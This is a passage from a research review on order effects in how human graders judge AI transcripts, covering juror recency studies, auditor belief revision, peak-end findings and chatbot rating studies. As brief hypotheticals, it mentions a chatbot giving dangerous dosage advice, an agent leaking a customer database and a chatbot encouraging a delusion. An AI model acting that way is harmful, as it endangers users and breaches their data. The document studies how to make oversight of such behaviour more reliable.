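Forgetting seems to explain the recency effect. When a week separated the two sides, people remembered much more about the side they had just heard. Forgetting doesn't explain the primacy effect, because when people had heard both sides a week earlier, neither was fresher, and Miller and Campbell's measure of memory did not account for the first side's advantage.

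A grader who reads a transcript in one sitting and gives a verdict immediately matches the first row of the table, where order made no difference. A prompt verdict therefore produces recency only if the early material has already faded. That is more likely with a run of several hundred agent actions, which a grader might start on Friday and finish on Monday. The experiment used a one-week gap, so for shorter breaks, such as a weekend or a lunch break, it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

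### Running opinions and a single verdict

Norman Anderson, who developed the averaging model, found a recency effect in 1959 when people gave successive opinions on prosecution and defence evidence presented in different orders. Furnham replicated the finding in 1986, as Qiao and Lagnado note in their review. Because people in these experiments gave several opinions, the results don't show how order affects people who give only one.

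Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) asked some mock jurors to estimate the probability of guilt after each new piece of evidence, and others only after all of it. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reports that the first group showed recency whether or not they had received background information, while the second showed it only if they had. Graders usually get background, such as the safety policy and a description of the test, so the single-judgement condition that resembles their work is the one that produced recency.

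Costabile and Klein (2005) came closest to measuring how much the position of evidence affects its weight. In their mock trial, either the first or the last witness gave the same incriminating evidence, and more jurors convicted when it came from the last. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, add that the pattern held whether or not the evidence was admissible, and also when jurors were told to withhold judgement until they had heard everything.

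Costabile and Klein suggested that the recency effect occurs because jurors put off their overall evaluation until someone asks for a decision, and then rely on whatever they remember most easily, which tends to be the latest evidence. Their analysis of what jurors recalled supported this. Jurors know the question in advance, as graders do, so this result counts against the argument that graders are safe from forgetting because they know the question and form an opinion as they read.

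*The impact of individual differences on jurors’ note taking during trials* also links recall to verdicts. Each additional piece of incriminating evidence that mock jurors recalled was associated with roughly double the odds of a guilty verdict, and each additional piece of non-incriminating evidence with roughly half the odds. The verdict could instead influence recall, since a juror who has decided to convict may find the incriminating evidence easier to remember.

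### How large the effect is

Engel and colleagues ran two experiments with a case in which a company accuses an employee of stealing from its safe. Participants read twelve pieces of information one at a time and could not go back. In the second experiment, 332 people read the incriminating evidence first, the exonerating evidence first, or the two kinds mixed together. Among those who judged only at the end, the average estimated probability of guilt was 54% when the exonerating evidence came last and 69% when the incriminating evidence came last. The published regression implies conviction rates of 28% and 55%, respectively.

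That is a large difference, but it came from moving all the evidence for one side. Even so, the evidence read last did not always decide the verdict. More than a quarter of the jurors convicted when the exonerating evidence came last, and nearly half acquitted when the incriminating evidence came last. The first experiment, with 221 people, compared the incriminating-first order only with the mixed order. It found a 12-point difference in the estimated probability of guilt and no significant direct effect on verdicts.

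The 15-point gap is compatible with Qiao and Lagnado's null result for people who answered at the end. Their participants saw four pieces of evidence together, which made it easier to compare early items with late ones.

Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Law and order effects*, varied the order of just four items. They gave 407 law students a short description of a murder, in which someone had shot a taxi driver in his car, and then evidence from an eyewitness, hair, shoeprints and CCTV. The students rated the likelihood of guilt from 0 to 100 before any evidence, after two items and after all four. The researchers had predicted primacy, on the theory that people cling to their first belief. These were the final ratings in the groups that saw two incriminating and two exonerating items:

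| Order of the four items | Average final rating of guilt |
|---|---|
| Incriminating, incriminating, exonerating, exonerating | 42.3 |
| Incriminating, exonerating, incriminating, exonerating | 42.7 |
| Exonerating, exonerating, incriminating, incriminating | 52.5 |
| Exonerating, incriminating, exonerating, incriminating | 54.6 |

The planned comparison, between the first and third rows, showed a recency effect of 0.42 standard deviations, usually considered small to moderate. The other two rows, where the evidence alternated, are more relevant to a question about the last exchange. Alternating the evidence did not remove the gap, and the ratings followed the last single item about as closely as they followed the last pair. The researchers did not separately test the difference between the two alternating groups, although it is nearly three standard errors. Each type of evidence came in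 an incriminating and an exonerating version, so the two groups may also have differed in which types counted against the suspect.

The students did not rate the last items as more important than the earlier ones. People can evidently give the ending extra weight without noticing, so asking graders whether the ending swayed them would be a poor check for recency effects.

Order had no significant effect on whether the students would convict. Maegherman and colleagues suggest that recency may therefore have limited practical consequences, but the experiment was too small to provide much evidence on this. If opinions follow a normal curve and order shifts them by 0.42 standard deviations, the shift changes about 17 verdicts in 100 if the threshold for conviction is in the middle of the curve. If the threshold is one and a half standard deviations higher, as it might be under a demanding standard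 of proof, the shift changes between 5 and 6. With about 70 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a real effect on verdicts.

### Judges, prosecutors and attorneys

Most mock jurors are students or people recruited online, and professionals might do better. Wojciechowski and colleagues tested 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. Participants read six summaries of real criminal cases, each with an incriminating and an exonerating part, and rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10.

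Final ratings were clearly higher when the incriminating part came last. The gap, estimated from the test statistic, was a little over half a standard deviation after allowing for differences between cases and between people. The effect did not differ significantly between the four groups. With only 18 prosecutors and a result just short of significance, a moderate difference can't be ruled out, but there was no evidence that judges are immune to the effect.

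The participants read printed booklets wherever and whenever they liked, and took between 20 and 50 minutes. They could turn back to earlier pages, so this experiment is closer to transcript grading than those in which the evidence disappears. The researchers could not check that everyone read the two parts in the intended order, but a laboratory follow-up also found a recency effect.

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, found a similar recency effect on the same six cases in two older OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, although it was much weaker in GPT-5.2. The models had the whole case in front of them when they gave a final rating, so order effects can occur even when the early text is still available. This doesn't show that people are affected for the same reason.

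### What a provisional verdict does

The Polish participants rated each case after both parts, and in some instances they had also rated it after the first part alone. The early rating strengthened recency by making the final rating more extreme in the direction of the second part. One might expect the opposite, since people might defend an opinion they have put in writing.

In an older experiment by Stone (1969), mock jurors read one side's case and marked a tentative verdict, then read the other side's case and marked another. The side they read first had a clear advantage.

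Engel and colleagues found neither pattern. Halfway through, they asked about half their participants which way they were leaning, and asking did not significantly change the effect of order. Of those who had seen only incriminating evidence by then, about 60% leaned towards guilt, but their final estimate of the probability of guilt averaged 53%. Of those who had seen only exonerating evidence, 12% leaned towards guilt, but their final estimate averaged 64%. People readily abandoned their early leanings, and the final estimates in both groups were further towards the later evidence than those of people who had seen a mixture.

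An evaluator therefore can't assume that asking graders for a provisional verdict halfway through a transcript would make them give more weight to the first half. In the two recent studies, doing so either made no clear difference or strengthened the recency effect.

### Evidence as a story

In models of belief updating, each item of evidence pushes a juror's opinion up or down. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed a different account, the story model, in which jurors use the testimony to build a narrative of what happened, including causes and motives. They then choose the verdict that best fits the narrative. A story is more convincing if it covers most of the evidence, is coherent and has no plausible alternative. On this account, an item's influence depends on its place in the story, which may have little to do with when the juror heard it.

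Their 1988 experiment tested this with a tape recording of a trial based on a real case. Get Revising's *Persuading a Jury* gives the sample as 130 paid American students, who listened separately and reached individual verdicts. They heard each side's evidence either in story order, following the events, or in the order the witnesses had testified. The conviction rate was 78% when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order and 31% when only the defence's was. The evidence was the same, and this 47-point difference is larger than the one Engel and colleagues produced by changing which side came last.

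*Diverging Decisions* describes how mock jurors made decisions more in line with the evidence when it was presented as a chronological narrative than when it was divided by legal issue. Pennington and Hastie argued that differences in how memorable the items were could not explain their findings.

A transcript's chronological order should help a grader build a story, especially when an early exchange has later consequences, because a grader who wants to explain the later event has to look for its cause. An isolated violation is easier to forget. If a chatbot gives dangerous dosage advice at exchange 3 and then spends twenty exchanges helping with a tax return, the grader's story is about the tax return, and the dosage advice does not fit it. Qiao and Lagnado mention that jurors in the story model may forget or play down evidence that does not fit their story.

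Reaching a verdict can also change how people see the evidence. Engel and colleagues had participants rate each piece of evidence in a neutral setting beforehand and again after the verdict. On average, the ratings moved towards the verdict by 4% to 5% of the scale. If graders score individual exchanges after deciding on the whole transcript, the decision probably affects those scores.

### Results that go the other way

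*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reviews experiments on the order of evidence within a single case and counts more findings of recency than of primacy. The primacy findings are still hard to dismiss. In 1982, Donald Pennington (not the Pennington of the story model) found more guilty verdicts when the strongest witness statements came first. Wells and colleagues (1985) found that the defence did better when it made its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's.

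An opening statement gives jurors a way to interpret the evidence that follows. The first message in a transcript may do the same for a grader. If the user starts by explaining that they are a nurse, the grader may read every later question about drugs in that light. This could produce a primacy effect even in a grader who gives the last exchange too much weight.

In experiments with DNA evidence and an alibi, Charman and colleagues (2016) found that the first item changed how people evaluated the second, while the second had more influence on the overall judgement of guilt. When someone grades a transcript, an early exchange could similarly affect how serious a later one looks, and the later one could still count for more in the overall grade.

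Some recency effects are very small. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues (2002), people put the probability of guilt at 0.72 on average when a weak defence followed a strong prosecution, and at 0.75 when the order was reversed. Other effects have failed to replicate. Bergus and colleagues found recency when family physicians made a diagnosis, but Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) re-examined the task with different presentation formats and found no order effect. They thought the format might partly explain the difference, along with an initial judgement in the original experiment that could have served as an anchor. A count of published findings may also overstate how common recency is, because significant results are easier to publish.

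### Auditors

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts are reliable and collects evidence piece by piece, some of it reassuring and some not. Auditing involves no opposing lawyers, and the auditor is looking for faults, so in both respects it is closer to safety grading than a trial is.

Ashton and Ashton (1988) ran five experiments with auditors on simplified cases. The auditors' beliefs depended on the order of the evidence and on whether they received it one piece at a time or all together. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, tested 251 experienced auditors on more detailed scenarios. When the evidence was all positive or all negative, order had no significant effect. With two pieces of mixed evidence, recency appeared only when auditors gave an opinion after each piece. With four pieces, it appeared whether they gave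 an opinion after each piece or a single opinion at the end.

The result with two pieces of evidence offers little reassurance about graders who enter one verdict, since even a short transcript contains more than two. The result with all-negative evidence is more encouraging for the any-violation rule, under which only violations count. But *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* found that recency was linked to the difference in value between two items even when both pointed the same way. A transcript with a mild violation and a severe one might therefore look worse when the severe one comes second. It would fail under the any-violation rule in either order, but its severity score could change.

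Experience does not reliably reduce recency effects in auditors. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that experience did reduce them. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, asked auditors how strongly they believed that a company's internal controls could prevent material errors, and had them revise their answer after each piece of evidence. The auditors showed a recency effect, and it was no smaller among the more experienced ones. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, also found that the order of evidence affected experienced tax professionals. Given these results and those from the Polish judges, it is unwise to assume that senior graders are free of the bias, although experience may help in some tasks.

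### From trials and audits to transcripts

Most juror experiments present two sides of similar strength and move a whole side at once, so the ending contains about half the case. A typical failed transcript has one or two violations among many harmless exchanges, and the last exchange is a small part of it. The results of these experiments are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of moving one reply. Costabile and Klein's design is a better model for transcripts because it moves one piece of evidence and keeps the rest of the trial the same.

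Jurors are also supposed to weigh the evidence. An alibi is a good reason to doubt an eyewitness, so a juror who hears the alibi last and gives it too much weight is wrong only about how much it should count. Graders who strictly apply the any-violation rule have nothing to weigh against a clear violation, so they should show a smaller recency effect than jurors.

Even under a strict rule, graders have to weigh whether a borderline reply is a violation. As with the bar for conviction, a small shift in opinion can reverse many verdicts on a reply that divides graders, but very few on a blatant violation.

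Access to the text is probably the largest practical difference between the trial experiments and transcript grading, and the experiments provide the least evidence about it. Engel and colleagues deliberately prevented people from rereading, which may have increased recency. The Polish judges and attorneys could turn back through the pages and still showed a recency effect. But nobody recorded how often they did so. They may never have reread the first part, or they may have reread it and still given it too little weight.

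## Peak-end studies of remembered experiences

Under the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment, good or bad, and its last moment. This usually goes with duration neglect, which *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) defines as little or no independent effect of an experience's length on how people evaluate it afterwards. The rule includes a recency effect, because the last moment counts for more than most earlier ones. But an intense enough earlier moment also keeps its influence, so the rule's prediction about early violations differs from that of the belief-updating models.

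### Adding a milder ending

In the best-known experiment, from *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice, once with each hand. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, it stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds and then warmed by about one degree over 30 more, which most students still found unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two (69%) chose the long one, although it contained all the discomfort of the short one and more.

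The students' choices depended on whether the ending felt better. They had reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. Most students could say which trial had lasted longer but did not use this when choosing. Graders could likewise remember an early exchange and still leave it out of their verdict.

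Reporting discomfort continuously might have drawn people's attention to the worst and last moments, so the researchers repeated the experiment without the reporting. This time 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. That majority is not quite statistically significant by itself, but the combined total of 46 out of 69 from both experiments would be unlikely by chance.

An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman (1992) is more like transcript grading, because people judged someone else's experience from a written record. They read a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made every five minutes, and judged how unpleasant the whole episode had been. They considered the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though it only added five more minutes of discomfort. Three ways of combining the numbers give different predictions:

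| Method | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 |
| Plain average | 5 | 4.75 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |

The sum predicts the wrong direction, and the plain average predicts a very small improvement. Across all series in the experiment, the peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variance in people's judgements, and duration accounted for only another 3%.

### Colonoscopy patients

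Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up kidney stones. The colonoscopy patients reported their pain every minute during procedures that lasted 4 to 69 minutes. Their later ratings of the total pain were strongly related to the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes, but not to the length of the procedure. Kahneman and colleagues add that the doctor and nurse in the room showed the same pattern when they rated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's own ratings.

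Those results are correlations, but a later trial randomized the ending. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman assigned 682 patients either to the usual procedure or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the modified ending and 2.5 without it, while peak pain was about 8 in both groups. Patients with the modified ending later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others.

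The effect is real but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The ending may not explain all of it, because average pain over the whole procedure was also 0.2 points lower in the modified group. The published figures imply that each extra point of average pain went with about 0.7 points more remembered discomfort, so the lower average would explain a drop of roughly 0.15. The observed drop in remembered discomfort was 0.5, with a margin of error from about 0.1 to 0.9. The ending probably influenced patients' ratings more than its length alone would explain, but the trial can't rule out that patients were simply averaging their pain over the whole procedure.

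The correlations in the same trial give the peak-end rule less support. Remembered discomfort correlated most strongly with average pain (0.56), followed by peak pain (0.44) and pain in the middle of the procedure (0.40). Its correlation with pain in the last three minutes was 0.33, lower than for peak pain and about the same as for the first three minutes (0.32).

### Separating the ending from the average

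The largest body of evidence comes from *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022). People's overall evaluations correlated at 0.58 with the peak and end taken together (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The first moment and the least intense moment had weaker effects, and duration had almost none.

The plain average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well as the peak and end did, so a high peak-end correlation doesn't show that people neglect the other moments. The peak and end are part of that average, and a painful procedure tends to be painful throughout.

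A little algebra shows how misleading a correlation for the ending can be. Suppose a judge gives n moments exactly equal weight, and any two moments correlate at ρ. The correlation between the last moment and the judge's overall rating is then

r = √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

If a judge weights ten moments equally and each pair of moments correlates at 0.4, the final moment correlates with the overall rating at 0.68, even though the judge has no recency effect. In transcripts, a model that is evasive or reckless in the last exchange has probably behaved similarly earlier, so the last exchange will correlate with the overall score even if graders ignore position.

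One remedy is to measure what the ending adds once the other predictors are known. Fredrickson and Kahneman did this with 32 students who continuously reported their feelings while watching short film clips, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some disturbing (an amputation). For the pleasant clips, the end still correlated with the overall rating at 0.25 after they controlled for the peak. For the disturbing clips, that correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the peak still correlated with the overall rating at 0.28 after they controlled for the end. However, the peak and end of the disturbing clips correlated with each other at 0.91, so the data could barely separate their effects. This is therefore only weak evidence that endings don't matter in unpleasant material.

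Ganzach and Yaor (2019), in *The Retrospective Evaluation of Positive and Negative Affect*, predicted a similar asymmetry. They argued that people remember negative information better, so negative evaluations should follow the peak more closely, and the end less closely, than positive evaluations do. If this carries over to safety grading, where the important moments are negative, the worst exchange should usually affect the grade more than the last one does.

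### Asking the question differently

How much the ending affects people's ratings may also depend on how they interpret the question. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, collected 131,575 reports of momentary happiness from 1,889 people over about four weeks. Afterwards, everyone rated their happiness in general. Some also rated how happy they had felt over the four weeks, and others estimated the average of their momentary reports.

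The researchers then used each person's mean, highest and last momentary reports together to predict these final ratings. A weight of 0.1 means that when that predictor was one standard deviation higher, the final rating tended to be 0.1 standard deviations higher, with the other two predictors held constant.

| Final question | Mean | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
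| Happiness over the past four weeks | 0.47 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.10 |
| Average answer during the study | 0.67 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |

The mean had by far the largest weight for every question. For the general question, adding the peak and the end raised the share of variance explained only from 45.7% to 48.1%, so the ending had some extra weight but was far from dominant.

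Asking for the average of specific earlier answers seems to have reduced the influence of the ending. But only 374 people answered that question, and the confidence interval for its end weight reaches 0.13, almost the same as the end weight for the general question. The peak also still distorted answers to this question, with a weight of 0.21 when Scharbert and colleagues defined the peak as a person's best week.

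"Is this conversation safe?" resembles the general question because it leaves the grader to decide how to combine the exchanges. Asking whether any exchange broke a named rule is more like the third question. The analogy is loose, though, since people rating their own happiness may be influenced by their mood as they answer. The patterns also differed for other feelings, as recalled anxiety depended more on the peak than on the end, and recalled stress showed no effect of the end.

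### Ratings of uneven video

Television engineers study how viewers combine good and bad moments into one score, because picture quality can drop for a few seconds within a clip. They can insert an identical fault at different points, which is much harder to do with a conversation. Aldridge and colleagues (1995) put the same impairments in either the first or the last 10 seconds of a 30-second video. Impairments at the end typically lowered ratings by about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than those at the start.

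In five experiments, Hands and Avons (2001, *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*) found that viewers rated 30-second sequences lower when the worst picture quality came at the end than when it came at the beginning. How long an impairment lasted had little effect on the ratings, and its peak intensity was the best predictor of them. The recency effect disappeared when viewers also rated the picture continuously.

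The video result doesn't conflict with the recency in Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step group, because someone rating a video continuously scores the picture at that moment, not the whole clip so far. It therefore suggests that scoring exchanges individually might help. One plausible reason is that a viewer who has already registered an early fault can draw on that judgement later.

Other studies make it doubtful that continuous rating always has this benefit. *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* (2001) compared the two kinds of judgement and still found that a change in quality influenced overall judgements more when it came late. Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, had people rate a three-minute video continuously and also give overall ratings to segments of 10 to 180 seconds. The model they used to connect the two kinds of rating includes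 both a recency effect, because the weight of each moment decays exponentially with its age, and a peak effect, because its averaging gives strong impairments extra weight.

### Severe and mild violations

In the belief-adjustment model, enough harmless exchanges after a severe violation can turn a fail into a pass. Under the peak-end rule, the violation is the peak, so it still affects the grade no matter how many harmless exchanges follow.

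A simple version of the rule shows when position would change a verdict. Score each exchange from 0 (harmless) to 3 (severe), and suppose the grader's impression of the transcript is

J = (1 − e) × peak + e × end

where e is the weight of the last exchange, between 0 and 1. If the only violation has severity v, then J equals v when it comes last and (1 − e)v when it comes earlier. If the grader fails any transcript with a J of at least t, position changes the verdict only when

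t ≤ v < t / (1 − e)

Take e = 0.5 and a fairly strict threshold of t = 0.75. Position then matters only for violations between 0.75 and 1.5 in severity:

| Violation | J if earlier | J if last |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (severity 1) | 0.5, pass | 1.0, fail |
| Severe (severity 3) | 1.5, fail | 3.0, fail |

So recency should affect verdicts most when violations are mild or ambiguous. Numerical scores could show the opposite, since moving the severe violation to the end raises J by 1.5, while moving the mild one raises it by only 0.5. Researchers who recorded only severity scores might conclude that recency matters more for severe violations, even though graders fail those transcripts wherever the violation appears.

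The prediction also depends on the threshold. A lenient grader who fails transcripts only at 2 or above would pass the transcript if the severe violation came early and fail it if the violation came last. The any-violation rule requires a low threshold, so graders who follow it should rarely pass a transcript in which they noticed a severe violation.

Graders may still fail to notice a severe violation if it isn't vivid. Under the peak-end rule, a moment's weight depends on how bad it seemed to the reader. If an agent leaks a customer database and the transcript shows only one dull line of output, the leak may be no more memorable than a minor breach, and just as subject to recency effects. In *Retrospective evaluations of sequences* (2015), Poirier, Kusev and colleagues found that the position of a negative item in a word list and how easily people could recall it both biased their ratings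 of the list's pleasantness.

Duration neglect matters more for severity scores than for pass or fail verdicts. A chatbot that encourages a delusion for fifteen exchanges may get about the same score as one that does so twice, if the worst exchange is equally bad. A lesser violation after a serious one could even improve a model's score. With e = 0.5, a transcript that peaks and ends at a severity of 3 has a J of 3, and adding an exchange with a severity of 1 lowers J to 2. This parallels the preference for the longer cold-water trial, and among the usual scoring rules, only a plain average would produce it.

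### Feeling an experience and reading about one

The research can be relevant to graders even though they don't suffer through a transcript as a patient suffers through a colonoscopy. The people judging the written discomfort series felt no discomfort themselves, and neither did the doctors and nurses. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001) extends the pattern to descriptions of whole lives. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable with some moderately bad years added than without them.

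The more important difference is in the question people were asked. There is no agreed way to calculate an answer to "How unpleasant was it?", so relying on two moments is a reasonable shortcut. The any-violation rule does not permit that shortcut, but none of these experiments gave people a similar rule and checked whether they followed it.

Graders also know what they will be asked before they start. In a second experiment, Fredrickson and Kahneman had 96 students rank film clips after seeing them all, but told only half of them about the ranking in advance. Students who knew ranked the longer versions of disturbing clips about one place worse out of eight than the shorter versions, while those who didn't know ranked them about half a place worse. Knowing about the ranking apparently made people give duration slightly more weight, but duration still had a small effect given that the long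 clips lasted about three times as long.

The ending of a transcript is harder to identify than the ending of a medical procedure. In a 1991 experiment by Barbara Fredrickson, people talked with a new acquaintance for several sessions and then evaluated the relationship. Their evaluations closely matched how they had felt in the last conversation if they believed the relationship was over. The match disappeared if they expected to meet again, even though the conversation was just as recent. Later research has also attributed some apparent end effects to processes other than position. A transcript that stops at a 20-turn limit has a last exchange but no real conclusion, so graders might give that exchange less weight than a final reply that completes the task or says goodbye.

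## Ratings of whole chatbot conversations

Developers have long asked people to rate conversations with chatbots, usually for quality rather than safety. In some studies, people scored the individual replies as well as the whole conversation, so researchers could estimate how much the reply at each position contributed to the overall rating. Transcript grading is closer to this task than to a mock juror's, but the findings conflict on whether early or late replies count for more. Most of the studies are also dated (2022 or earlier), and in two of the studies a person wrote the chatbot's replies.

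### Estimating position weights from ratings

Researchers usually estimate position weights by regression. Someone scores each reply, and often the same person rates the whole conversation. The regression then finds the weights, or coefficients, that best predict the overall ratings from the reply scores. If replies are scored 0 or 1 and the sixth reply's coefficient is 0.5, a score of 1 on the sixth reply is associated with an overall rating half a point higher than a score of 0, provided the other scores stay the same.

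The coefficients estimate position weights well only if nothing else that affects the rating varies with the marks, which is hard to guarantee in natural conversations.

### Studies that found recency

Smith and colleagues applied this method to roughly 70 conversations with each of four chatbots, none with more than about 3 billion parameters. Each conversation ended after six messages from each side. Workers marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like and interesting, and the researchers averaged the three marks. Coefficients were generally larger for later replies, which the researchers call a possible recency bias. They suggest that workers may have remembered the latest replies best.

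Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, used 40 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another. Five workers rated each dialogue. They scored three hand-picked replies for relevance and interest, then rated the whole dialogue on a new page and could not go back. If the other person accepted a film suggested in the final turn, that success affected the overall rating more than the earlier turns did. About 11% of the workers' comments explaining their ratings mentioned success at the end. Raters often forgave earlier failures, and 43% of the irrelevant replies came from dialogues that most raters still found satisfactory.

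However, when the user accepts a film at the end, the recommender has also succeeded at its task. Raters' scores for task completion correlated with their overall impression at 0.83, so they may have valued the success itself, regardless of when it came. The study also scored only three replies per dialogue, too few to show how a reply's weight changes from one position to the next.

Two other studies also suggest a recency effect but give less detail. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) analysed written and spoken conversations, including 687 conversations between real users and a voice-based chatbot, which had about 12 turns on average. It reports that later turns had more effect on overall scores, but not how much more. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) describes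 a laboratory study where people used a search engine for complex tasks that took several queries. Their satisfaction with the whole session correlated most strongly with the last query.

### A larger study that favoured early turns

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found the opposite in 1,131 dialogues, about four times as many as Smith and colleagues had. Over 45 days, 51 people asked their own questions through a chat service, where 25 others acted as the search system and looked up the answers. After each dialogue, the user scored each turn from 0 to 4 and then scored the whole dialogue.

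Instead of estimating a separate coefficient for each position, the researchers fitted a smooth curve of weights that could rise, fall or bend. They then took pairs of dialogues from the same user and tested whether a weighted average of the turn scores could predict which one the user had rated higher. Predictions were best when the curve gave more weight to early turns. The table shows the results when they combined scores by taking the mean:

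| Source of the turn scores | Accuracy with equal weights | Accuracy with position weights |
|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| Outside readers | 66.5% | 68.0% |

The gains are small, and none of Chu and colleagues' models that added only position weights did significantly better than a simple unweighted model. Position did improve predictions more than a random feature fitted with the same flexible curve, so the pattern probably doesn't come just from fitting extra parameters.

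Equal weights predicted users' ratings nearly as well as the best curve did. When the turns in a dialogue tend to get similar scores, many sets of weights give almost the same predictions, so this result doesn't show that position hardly matters. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence for primacy, and it doesn't rule out a modest recency effect in other kinds of conversation.

### Length, content and the order of rating

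Dialogue length may explain the conflict. Chu and colleagues' dialogues had only about three replies from the system, compared with six in Smith and colleagues' chats. A user is unlikely to forget the first of three replies, so forgetting, one source of recency effects, is mostly absent in the shorter dialogues.

The early replies also differed in content. The first reply in a search dialogue usually addresses the user's question, but in Smith and colleagues' chats it was often just a greeting, because the worker always opened with "Hi!" When workers chose between replies from two chatbots, the stronger one's advantage was usually smaller in the first turn or two, and Smith and colleagues suggest that greetings may be harder to judge. A mark for a greeting is a weak measure of quality, so it should have a small coefficient even if the worker remembers the greeting perfectly. Both length and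 content differed between the two studies, so we can't tell which mattered more.

The type of rater doesn't explain the conflict. In both studies, the overall ratings came from first-party raters (people who had taken part in the conversation). Chu and colleagues also used outside readers' scores for individual turns, but only to predict the users' own overall ratings.

The order of rating may have affected the results. In Smith and colleagues' study, workers rated each reply as it arrived and gave an overall rating after the sixth. In Chu and colleagues' study, users finished the dialogue, then went back through it to score each turn before rating the whole. Going back would have reminded them of the early turns. This could weaken a recency effect, but it doesn't explain why early turns would get more weight, since users had still scored the last turn most recently.

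Scoring the turns first probably also affected the overall ratings. Chu and colleagues think users referred to their turn scores when they rated the whole dialogue, which may help explain why those scores predicted the ratings so much better than outside readers' scores did. An overall rating given after a full set of turn scores may therefore poorly reflect how someone would have combined the turns without scoring them first.

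A turn's quality also affected its weight. One of Chu and colleagues' models worked best after they converted the five grades, from 0 to 4, into 1, 4, 4, 20 and 60 points, so that one excellent turn counted as much as fifteen poor or middling ones. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (Liu, Zhou and Wilson, 2021) compared several ways to summarise a search conversation and found that its single highest relevance score correlated most strongly with satisfaction. This resembles the peak in the peak-end rule. Someone looking for information can ignore useless answers once a good one arrives, but under the any-violation rule, good answers do not offset a dangerous one. Position weights that are accurate for satisfaction might therefore be wrong for safety.

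### Users and outside readers

Safety graders are usually third parties who only read the conversation. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) compared third-party ratings with users' own ratings of spoken conversations between Amazon Alexa users and a chatbot. Users rated their own conversations from 1 to 5. Annotators later used the complete conversation to mark each of the chatbot's replies as appropriate or not and to give their own overall rating. The average mark for the replies correlated at 0.50 with the annotators' overall ratings but at only 0.16 with the users'.

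One explanation Ghazarian and colleagues give is that the annotators could reread the conversation, while the users had only heard it and may have forgotten the earlier parts. If so, graders who have the text should do better than users at taking early exchanges into account. But the annotators gave both the marks and the overall ratings, while the users gave no marks, so some of the 0.50 comes from annotators being consistent with themselves.

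The users were also reacting to things the marks didn't capture. An automatic measure of how positive the users sounded, based partly on their voices, correlated at 0.38 with their ratings. So forgetting can't explain all of the gap. These correlations also don't directly measure the effect of a reply's position, because a plain average gives every reply the same weight.

Chu and colleagues examined 33 dialogues in which a user and the outside readers differed by at least two grades. Users complained that replies were too short, too slow or aggressive in tone. Some of these faults, such as slow replies, are hard to notice when reading the dialogue afterwards. This matters less in safety grading, because a reader can see a forbidden instruction as well as the user can.

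### Agreement through revision and discussion

The outside readers in Chu and colleagues' study disagreed so much at first that the researchers had them revise their scores in stages. The nine readers worked in groups of three, and each group scored the same dialogues. When the three disagreed, they moved on to the next stage. Agreement on the whole-dialogue scores, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is chance), rose at every stage:

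| Stage | What the readers did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Scored each dialogue alone | −0.13 |
| First revision | Learned that the group disagreed and reviewed the dialogue alone | 0.18 |
| Second revision | Saw the other two readers' original scores | 0.40 |
| Discussion | Met and tried to reach a shared score | 0.96 |

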